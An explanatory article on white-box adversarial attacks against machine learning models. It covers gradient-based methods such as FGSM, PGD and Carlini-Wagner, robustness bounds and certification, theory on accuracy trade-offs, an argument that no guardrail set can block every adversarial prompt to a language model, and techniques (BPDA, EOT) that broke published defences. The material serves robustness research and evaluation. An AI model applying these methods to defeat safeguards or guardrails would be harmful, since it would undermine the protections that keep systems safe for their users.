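# White-box adversarial attacks as a tool for finding and fixing weaknesses in machine learning models: the case for and against

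## What a white-box attack is and what it is used for

In a white-box adversarial attack, someone who can see inside a machine learning model uses that knowledge to compute inputs that make the model fail. The technique belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of how trained systems behave when someone tries to make them fail. Researchers have applied it to image classifiers, speech recognisers, malware detectors and language models. Few real attackers can see this much of their target. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) says the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face and to evaluate possible protections.

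In an early example, Christian Szegedy and colleagues took a picture of a dog and added a pattern of changes too faint for a person to notice. AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, then classified the picture as an ostrich. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reproduces this example with the pattern exaggerated so that readers can see it. Researchers call such an input an *adversarial example*, meaning that somebody has altered it on purpose so that the model gets it wrong, without changing its true label (here, "dog").

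The network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. It combines these numbers with its *parameters*, often many millions of them, to produce a score for every category. The *loss* measures how bad the answer is, and is low when the network gives the true label a high probability. Engineers train the network by calculating how the loss responds to each parameter, then adjusting all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. To find the pattern, a white-box attacker makes nearly the same calculation but holds the parameters fixed and works out how the loss responds to each pixel. The result is the *input gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest.

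### Describing the attacker

A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies the attacker. In their guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a robustness claim can't be tested because no experiment would count against it.

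An attacker may aim to cause any error (an *untargeted* attack) or a particular one (a *targeted* attack). With a malware detector, the only error that usually matters is classifying a malicious program as harmless.

White-box and black-box attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the architecture and all the parameters and can therefore compute gradients exactly. NIST's definition also includes the training data. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. If the system returns its scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making many small changes to an input and recording how the scores change. If it returns only the final answer, the attacker has to find places where the answer changes and search along the boundary between two labels. One method of this kind, the Boundary Attack, often finds changes about as small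 as those of the best white-box attacks, according to Carlini and colleagues, but it needs many more queries. NIST calls intermediate cases gray-box, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker may also compute examples on a different model and hope that they also fool the target.

Carlini and colleagues justify assuming an attacker who knows everything by appealing to Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography. Under this rule, a designer should expect the enemy to learn how the system works, and should keep secret only something small and easy to replace, like a key. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less, but the converse does not hold.

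That leaves capabilities. An attacker who could repaint the whole picture would simply replace the dog with an ostrich, and the network would be right to say so. Researchers therefore set a *perturbation budget*, written ε, the largest change the attacker may make. They measure it with a norm, a formula for the size of a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

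- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Every pixel may move, but none by more than ε.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, which stays small when many pixels move a little.
- L0 is the number of pixels that differ, however much each has moved.

An attack can succeed even when the allowed change to the input is tiny. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, output any label they chose by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, which is invisible to the eye.

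Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work suggesting that such norms approximate human perception reasonably well, though they grant that none perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. In some domains, a change need not be small. A malware author, for example, can rewrite a file freely as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues defend norm budgets more narrowly, arguing that they are precise enough to support careful work and that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Withstanding those small changes does not show that a model will also withstand realistic conditions.

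### The attack as an optimisation problem

With a budget fixed, the attack becomes a problem in mathematics. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it in the form that most later work uses. Let x be the original input, y its true label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

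maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A toy case shows how much the gradient is worth here. Take a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, the current score is 2, and the attacker may move each input by at most ε = 0.03. (On an image that would be about 8 of the 255 steps between black and white, the budget Mądry and colleagues allow on small colour photographs.)

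An attacker who can read the weights lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Changing an input by ε = 0.03 lowers the score by 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003. Changing a thousand inputs lowers it by 3, from 2 to −1, which flips the answer to "no". Any ε above 0.02 would have been enough.

Now suppose the attacker cannot see the weights and tosses a coin for each input to decide whether to move it up or down by the same 0.03. Each move still shifts the score by 0.003, but about half push it the wrong way, so the shifts mostly cancel. The total shift is typically 0.003 × √1000, or about 0.1. To flip the answer, at least 834 of the 1,000 moves would have to push the score the right way. The chance of that is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰, which is too small for repeated random tries to succeed in practice.

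The gap between the informed attacker's shift and a random one widens with the number of inputs, which can reach hundreds of thousands for an image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an informed attacker who changes each input by ε shifts the score by ε·m·n. This shift grows in proportion to n, while the random shift grows only with the square root of n.

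In the same toy model, an attacker who sees the score to three decimal places can slightly change one input at a time and learn the sign of every weight in about 1,000 queries. If the attacker sees only "yes" or "no", those changes reveal nothing because the answer stays "yes", so the attacker must first find an input close to the point where the answer changes.

### One step and many steps

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance it is approximately so, and the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues exploits this. Write g for the input gradient at x. For a small change δ,

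L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while no δᵢ exceeds ε in size. Each term can be settled separately: where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and where it is negative, −ε. So the whole attack is one line,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. It takes a single gradient calculation. For a linear classifier with two answers the method is exact, and it reproduces the move against every weight in the toy example. Goodfellow and colleagues ran that case on real data too. Their linear model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and after the attack, at ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate was 99%.

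FGSM also works on ordinary neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trained one to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues took successes of this sort as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, but this explanation may be wrong. It assumes that the original image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly where networks stop behaving linearly along a given path and found that the two images did not lie in the same region. It also found more breaks in linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

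The breaks have a practical consequence as well. If the gradient changes along the way, a single long step taken on the strength of the first reading may end up in a poor place. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many short steps and reads the gradient afresh at each one. With an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
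3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values in the range a real image can have.
5. Go back to step 2 until the steps run out, then start again from another random point if time allows.

Steps 2 to 4 together make up the update formula

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

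in which Π stands for the clipping, or *projection*, of step 4. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of α = 0.01 within a budget of 0.3.

This procedure may not find the worst input, because a network's loss has many separate peaks and PGD climbs whichever one it starts under. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended on peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that their search could have missed a much higher, isolated peak.

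The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change δ to an image x that produces a chosen wrong label. It does this by minimising ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f measures how far the wrong label's raw score is below the highest of the other scores, and is zero once the wrong label scores highest. A smaller constant c gives more weight to keeping the change small, so the attacker searches for the smallest c that still yields the wrong label.

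### What the attack measures

Researchers usually summarise a model's performance under attack by its *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs it still gets right under the worst change within the budget. Nobody can calculate this exactly for most networks, so researchers run an attack and report the accuracy that remains. The figure therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. Results from Mądry and colleagues illustrate this for one network trained on adversarial examples of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network and the budget are the same in every row.

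| Attack | Model on which the attack was computed | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | the network itself | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

Testing this network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by ten points. The true figure is at most 45.8%, and probably somewhat lower, because the two attacks may succeed on different images and an input counts as robust only if it survives both. A weak attack can even lead to impossible claims. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 using only FGSM. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier could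 reach 70% accuracy against such an attacker.

A successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the model is robust. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats robustness measured under white-box attack as an upper bound on true worst-case robustness, since a better attack may exist, and as a lower bound on robustness to attackers who know less. The lower bound holds only if the white-box attack was run well. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this by also running attacks that use no gradients. If these do better, something is probably interfering with the gradients, and the white-box figure overstates the model's robustness.

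Robust accuracy also discards information. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) objects that a model scores zero on an input whether one permitted change defeats it or nearly all do. The toy classifier's worst-case accuracy on its input is zero, even though fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the coin-toss changes flip its answer. Whether that makes it fragile depends on whether one is asking about the worst case or about the share of changes that succeed.

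### Three purposes

In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Nicholas Carlini, whose attack with David Wagner appears above, said that researchers might want to improve general-purpose robustness, robustness against worst-case attacks, or robustness against practical attacks. People often shift from one goal to another, and a white-box attack is relevant to each in a different way.

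General robustness is robustness to unintended variation, such as noise, blur, bad light or an odd camera angle. The toy classifier has plenty of this robustness, at least against random noise of size 0.03. A white-box attack is a harsh test of general robustness, and a model that fails it may never cause problems in ordinary use.

A white-box attack is the natural way to test a model's worst case. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test of a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. An optimiser that searches directly for failures may reveal the difference. If a strong attacker cannot cause an error, that is good evidence that chance will not cause one either, though only for the kinds of change the attack's budget allows.

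Robustness to practical attacks depends on facts that can't be computed from gradients, such as who would attack the system, what they would gain and what access they have. Carlini and colleagues note that few people may attempt the field's standard example, doctoring a road sign to mislead a self-driving car, because there is little money in it. Spammers try to get past spam filters every day, usually without being able to see the filters' parameters. According to the guide, work on a particular spam filter needs a very different evaluation from work on the worst-case behaviour of a car's vision system.

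In 2022, Carlini was pessimistic about the worst-case research programme. He said cryptographers had a "basically perfect" cipher in under six years, while researchers in his own field were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. One of his slides reads, "Who even is the adversary here?" He thought progress was still possible against practical attacks and called for more work on attacking and defending practical systems.

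Advocates claim that white-box attacks find failures random testing would never reach, expose defences that only appear to work, and produce examples that can be used to train more robust models (*adversarial training*). They add that a model that withstands a well-run white-box attack should be safe from weaker attackers. Critics reply that results from one model often do not carry over to another, and that publishing an attack may help someone use it. They also argue that real attackers seldom have access to gradients and usually use simpler methods, and that small, norm-bounded changes are a poor model of what these attackers do.

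## Theory: what an attack can prove and what it cannot

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it has none, because a better attack might succeed. Attacks can therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a *certificate*, a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a given input.

### Upper and lower bounds

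Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack then makes it misclassify 500 of those, leaving 450 correct, so its robust accuracy is at most 45%. A certification method proves that 300 of the correct answers cannot change under any attack with the same perturbation budget, so robust accuracy is at least 30%.

The width of that range comes from 150 images that the attack failed to flip and the method failed to certify. A stronger attack can only lower the upper bound, and a better certification method can only raise the lower one. If an attack ever flips one of the 300 certified images, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

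For a linear classifier, the upper and lower bounds on robustness are equal. Moving every input by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score as much as any change within the budget can. This attack changes the toy classifier's answer whenever ε is above 0.02, and the same calculation proves that no attack within the budget can change it when ε is below 0.02.

Robustness is harder to prove for neural networks. *Exact* methods translate the network into logical constraints or an integer optimisation problem, then either find a change that flips the answer or prove that none exists. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) knew of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual units), and even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.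 *Conservative* methods handle larger networks by overestimating how far the network's outputs could move. If the answer holds even under the overestimate, the input is certified. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. A low certified accuracy may therefore mean that the model is fragile or only that the overestimate was too loose, just as a high accuracy under attack may mean only that the attack was weak.

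### A certificate from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* gets round the difficulty by certifying a different classifier. It starts from any base classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the noisy copy through f, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every altered image within an L2 distance of

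R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.66, or about 1.16. If f is much less consistent under noise, with p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4, the radius shrinks to 0.13.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Among all base classifiers that answer A with probability p_A on noisy copies of x, the one that does worst when the centre of the noise moves from x to x + δ is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its probability of answering A after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the first example above, a change of length 1 could reduce the probability of A from 99% to 63% at worst, so g would still answer A.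 The method scales to large networks because the argument doesn't depend on the inner workings of f. No larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone.

A classifier that usually withstands very large random changes must also withstand small deliberate ones. The toy classifier withstood random changes and still failed under attack, but that attack was larger than the guarantee covers. Noise with σ = 0.5 on 1,000 inputs typically has an L2 length of about 16, and the toy classifier still answers correctly about 90% of the time under it. The formula then gives a radius of 0.63, which is exactly the distance to the classifier's boundary. The earlier attack moved every input by 0.03, a change of length 0.95, which is outside that radius.

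The price is accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy of g without attack | Certified L2 radius | Share of images classified correctly and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but destroys detail that f needs. The radii are also small. A change of length 1.0 is enough to shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Shifting every colour value in a 224-by-224 image by 8 steps, the limit that Mądry and colleagues set for small photographs, makes a change of length 12. An L2 certificate at 3.0 and an L∞ attack at 8 steps therefore bound different quantities, so the two figures don't form a meaningful range.

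Smoothing has other drawbacks. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Their certificate holds with 99.9% confidence, and even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The prediction procedure also abstains when no answer clearly leads, and an attacker can force it to abstain with a change smaller than the certified radius.

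These figures date from 2019, and the method has since improved. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that certified larger radii by training the base classifier on adversarial examples. White-box attacks can thus help raise the lower bound as well as reduce the upper one. The overview also lists a series of negative results on smoothing.

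### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Bounds of this kind describe an existing model. Theorists have also asked what the best possible model could achieve, because the answer determines whether better engineering could remove the flaw that an attack reveals. Robust training often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which no classifier can avoid this trade-off.

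Each example in their data has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- x₁ equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise.
- The other d features each equal ηy plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. Averaging the weak features shrinks the noise to 0.01 while the signal stays at 0.03. A classifier that uses only the sign of this average is therefore right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only x₁.

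Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature changes its mean from ηy to −ηy, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. The classifier that was right 99.9% of the time is now almost always wrong. The classifier that uses x₁ alone keeps its 95% accuracy, because x₁ is always +1 or −1 and a change of 0.06 is too small to flip its sign.

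Tsipras and colleagues prove that every other classifier faces the same conflict. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

(p / (1 − p)) · δ.

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% standard accuracy and to 95% at 95% standard accuracy. The classifier based on x₁ reaches this last limit.

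The proof uses inputs in which x₁ points to one label and the weak features point to the other. In ordinary data these conflicts arise when x₁ is wrong, which is 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow x₁ in at most one fifth of the conflicts. The attacker creates the same kind of conflict in the 95% of examples where x₁ is right. The classifier still follows x₁ at most one fifth of the time, so it classifies at most 19% of all examples correctly this way. In the remaining 5%, x₁ was already wrong and the attack makes the weak features wrong too. A classifier could get these right only by contradicting both x₁ and the weak features, and it would then lose far more accuracy on ordinary data than it gained under attack.

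More data does not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. On this account, the model relies on patterns that really do predict the label but that an attacker can reverse with small changes to the input, so the attack has not exposed a bug. Tsipras and colleagues also show that ordinary training of a standard linear classifier on such data gives over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while training it against the attacker gives p for both.

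It is doubtful how far this carries over to photographs. When an attacker shifts a typical example of class +1 in the numerical case above, the weak features favour class −1 so heavily that the odds for that class are more than three million to one, even after allowing for x₁. A perfectly informed observer who saw only the altered input would therefore also give the "wrong" answer. But people still see a dog when faint noise is added to a picture of one. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a task for which no classifier is both robust and very accurate, and that humans seem to be a counterexample for images. They reply that people score below machine learning models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

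Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in real image data. They call a dataset *r-separated* if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured L∞ distances, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, in four image collections, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's categories).

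| Dataset | Usual attack budget ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The distance exceeds 2ε in every case, excluding a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in the last two datasets. Test images were at least as far from training images of other classes.

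If the whole distribution is r-separated, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust by measuring the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and choosing the closest class. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods. The robust models they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy, and *dropout*, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed those gaps for two of the robust methods.

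The theorem is sound, but the measurements support it less than they appear to. It requires the classes to be separated across every image the distribution could produce, and the measurements cover only a finite sample. Yang and colleagues grant this and argue that close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. But the data of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same check, even though their theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. In 50,000 examples with the numbers used above, any two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while 2ε is only 0.12. High-dimensional samples are far apart whether or not the classes overlap. People's ability to recognise the altered pictures is a better reason to think that robust and accurate image classifiers are possible.

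### How much data robustness needs

Even where a robust classifier exists, finding it may take more examples than finding an accurate one. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how many more for a simple distribution. Its two classes are Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^¼, so in high dimensions it is much larger than the coordinates of θ.

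One labelled example is nevertheless enough for 99% standard accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. For 99% robust accuracy against an L∞ attacker with ε up to ¼, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough, and one is still enough when ε is below about ¼·d^(−¼). Schmidt and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for every learning algorithm. Given fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

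A numerical case shows why robustness takes more training examples. Let d = 10,000 and σ = 5, with every coordinate of θ equal to +1 or −1. Weights taken from a single example are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 coordinates, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker can shift each input coordinate in the direction its weight makes harmful, so that the errors in the weights add up instead of cancelling. With a budget of ε = 0.25, this attack lowers accuracy to about half. If the learner averages five examples instead, the errors in the weights shrink by a factor of √5, and accuracy under the same attack is again above 99.9%.

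Needing five examples instead of one is a minor problem. The result leaves its constants unspecified, so it shows only how the gap grows with dimension. Going from CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels square, to images 224 pixels square multiplies d by 49 and the required number of examples by 7, if ε stays the same.

To prove the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues consider what can be inferred about θ from n examples. The best estimate is near their average, shrunk towards zero, and with few examples all its coordinates are small. If they are all below ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from new examples of one class and add it to those of the other. Given only the n examples, both classes then have the same distribution, so no rule learned from those examples can separate them.

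Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values needs only one example, for any ε below 1, because the rounding undoes the attack. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to a network sharply reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10 the same layer made no noticeable difference. Under attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all its training images correctly but only 47% of test images, which suggests too little data.

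Later work has qualified the idea that more data solves the problem. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into a part that measures whether predictions stay the same under attack and a part that measures whether they are correct. Only the second part needs labels, so much of the extra data can be unlabelled, which is usually cheaper to collect. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, found that in the same two kinds of distribution, adversarially trained models do worse than standard ones on unaltered inputs, and that more data can widen this gap before narrowing it.

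An engineer cannot tell from a successful attack alone whether the cause is a poor architecture, too few training examples or a genuine conflict in the data.

### The argument that no set of guardrails is enough

*Robust AI Security and Alignment*, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev (2026), offers a broader impossibility result for language models. It extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth, to the *guardrails* that keep an AI system from answering prohibited requests. NIST says in its announcement that the proof shows no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

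In the 2025 preprint, Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the proof is valid. Prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited. There are infinitely many prohibited prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless remark in front of it. The proof then follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

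1. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. Some prohibited prompts are therefore beyond the reach of every program that short.
2. Suppose the checker could verify this fact for some particular prompt x.
3. One could then write a program that goes through all prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts one, and prints the prompt in question. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program needs only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down.
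4. For large n the program is much shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program so short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a fact.

The argument establishes that no checker can prove every truth about prohibited prompts. But the truths it cannot prove concern the length of the programs that print a prompt, and a guardrail only needs to know whether the prompt is prohibited. Moreover, Vassilev takes every prompt in the proof from the set that the policy blocks. The further conclusion, that every policy will let some harmful prompt through, does not follow. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is a counterexample, because it is a finite rule and lets nothing through. Such a system would be useless, but any valid version of the claim would need a premise about how much the system must still answer, and the theorem has none.

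Real systems limit prompt length, so the set of possible prompts is finite and a complete list of prohibited ones could exist in principle. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case. He also points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that would fit, and that human language offers a practically unlimited number of ways to disguise a request. Both points are more persuasive than the analogy with Gödel.

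*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, concludes that deductive results of this kind rule out 100% guarantees of security. It also warns that some impossibility theorems are too specific, or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use. Both points apply here. Few engineers expected a perfect guardrail, and the theorem does not establish how many prompts would defeat an imperfect one, how long they would take to find, or whether access to the model's gradients would speed up the search. Vassilev notes that the proof does not show attackers how to find such prompts. If the only successful prompt took a billion years to find, NIST's claim would still be true and the system would be safe in practice.

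NIST's practical advice depends on how much effort an attack takes, which is unknown. It recommends that organisations constantly search for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more effort than attackers can manage. To know whether a system has reached that point, someone has to attack it and record the effort required.

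## Re-testing published defences with stronger attacks

The most complete record of such attacks is for image classifiers. Researchers publish *defences*, which are changes to a network, its training or its inputs meant to make it robust, and other researchers then attack those defences with full knowledge of how they work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

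Designers of published defences had usually attacked their own defence first and reported the accuracy that remained. That figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the strongest attack, and it can be far too high if the designers' attack failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. According to Carlini and colleagues, the most common reason is *gradient masking*, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

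The toy classifier with 1,000 inputs shows the effect if its designer rounds every input to the nearest 0.01 before multiplying it by its weight. A tiny change to an input then almost always leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the input gradient is zero. FGSM, which follows the sign of the gradient, leaves the inputs unchanged, and the defence appears perfect. But an attacker who moves every input by 0.03 against the sign of its weight still moves every rounded value by exactly three steps of 0.01. The score drops by 3, as it did without the rounding, and the answer flips.

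### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested the defences in the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences, that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model. The other two used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below the claimed levels.

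Nine papers is a small sample, but nobody picked them for looking weak, so the proportion is informative about the field that year. One of the seven is a doubtful case because it was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its authors said they had not intended it as a defence.

The gradients failed for different reasons. Some defences contained a step with no usable slope, like the rounding above. Some added randomness at test time, so a gradient computed on one run was unreliable for the next. Others processed the image in a long loop before classifying it, and a gradient that passes back through many steps tends to vanish or explode. For example, if each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it is left.

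Many defences without a usable slope place a processing step g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). The step is supposed to clean the image without altering it much, so g(x) ≈ x. *Backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA) takes advantage of this. The attacker runs the real g to compute the output, but calculates the gradient as if g had done nothing. Doing nothing has a slope of 1, which gives

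∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂).

The attacker cleans the current image x̂ with g, computes the plain classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to change x̂. On the rounded toy classifier, this recovers the sign of every weight at once. If g changes the image too much for this to work, the attacker substitutes another smooth function that resembles g. The gradients are then slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

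The stand-in should be used only to calculate the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the output, attacks on some defences became much weaker or failed completely, presumably because the attacker was optimising against a different network from the real one.

One of the defences Athalye and colleagues broke was *thermometer encoding*, which turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged. The designers knew that ordinary gradients would not work, so they tested the defence with a special attack, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50%. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a smooth ramp when calculating gradients, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

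For randomised defences, the repair is to average. If the defence applies a random transformation t to each image, *expectation over transformation* (EOT) uses the gradient

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · [∇ₓ f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ f(tₖ(x))],

where t₁ to tₖ are separate random draws. The part of the gradient that varies from draw to draw shrinks with the square root of k, while the part they share remains. Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that randomly switched off units in the network. Another defence resized each image at random and then padded it at random to 331 pixels square, which allows about 12,500 versions of the same picture. Its designers dismissed an attack over a large number of random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced its accuracy to zero.

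When a defence passes its input through a long loop g, Athalye and colleagues propose searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker writes x = h(z), with h chosen so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and optimises z, so the gradient never has to pass through the loop. In some cases, approximating the whole loop with BPDA also works.

These are the cases in which Athalye and colleagues quote a figure from the designers:

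| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

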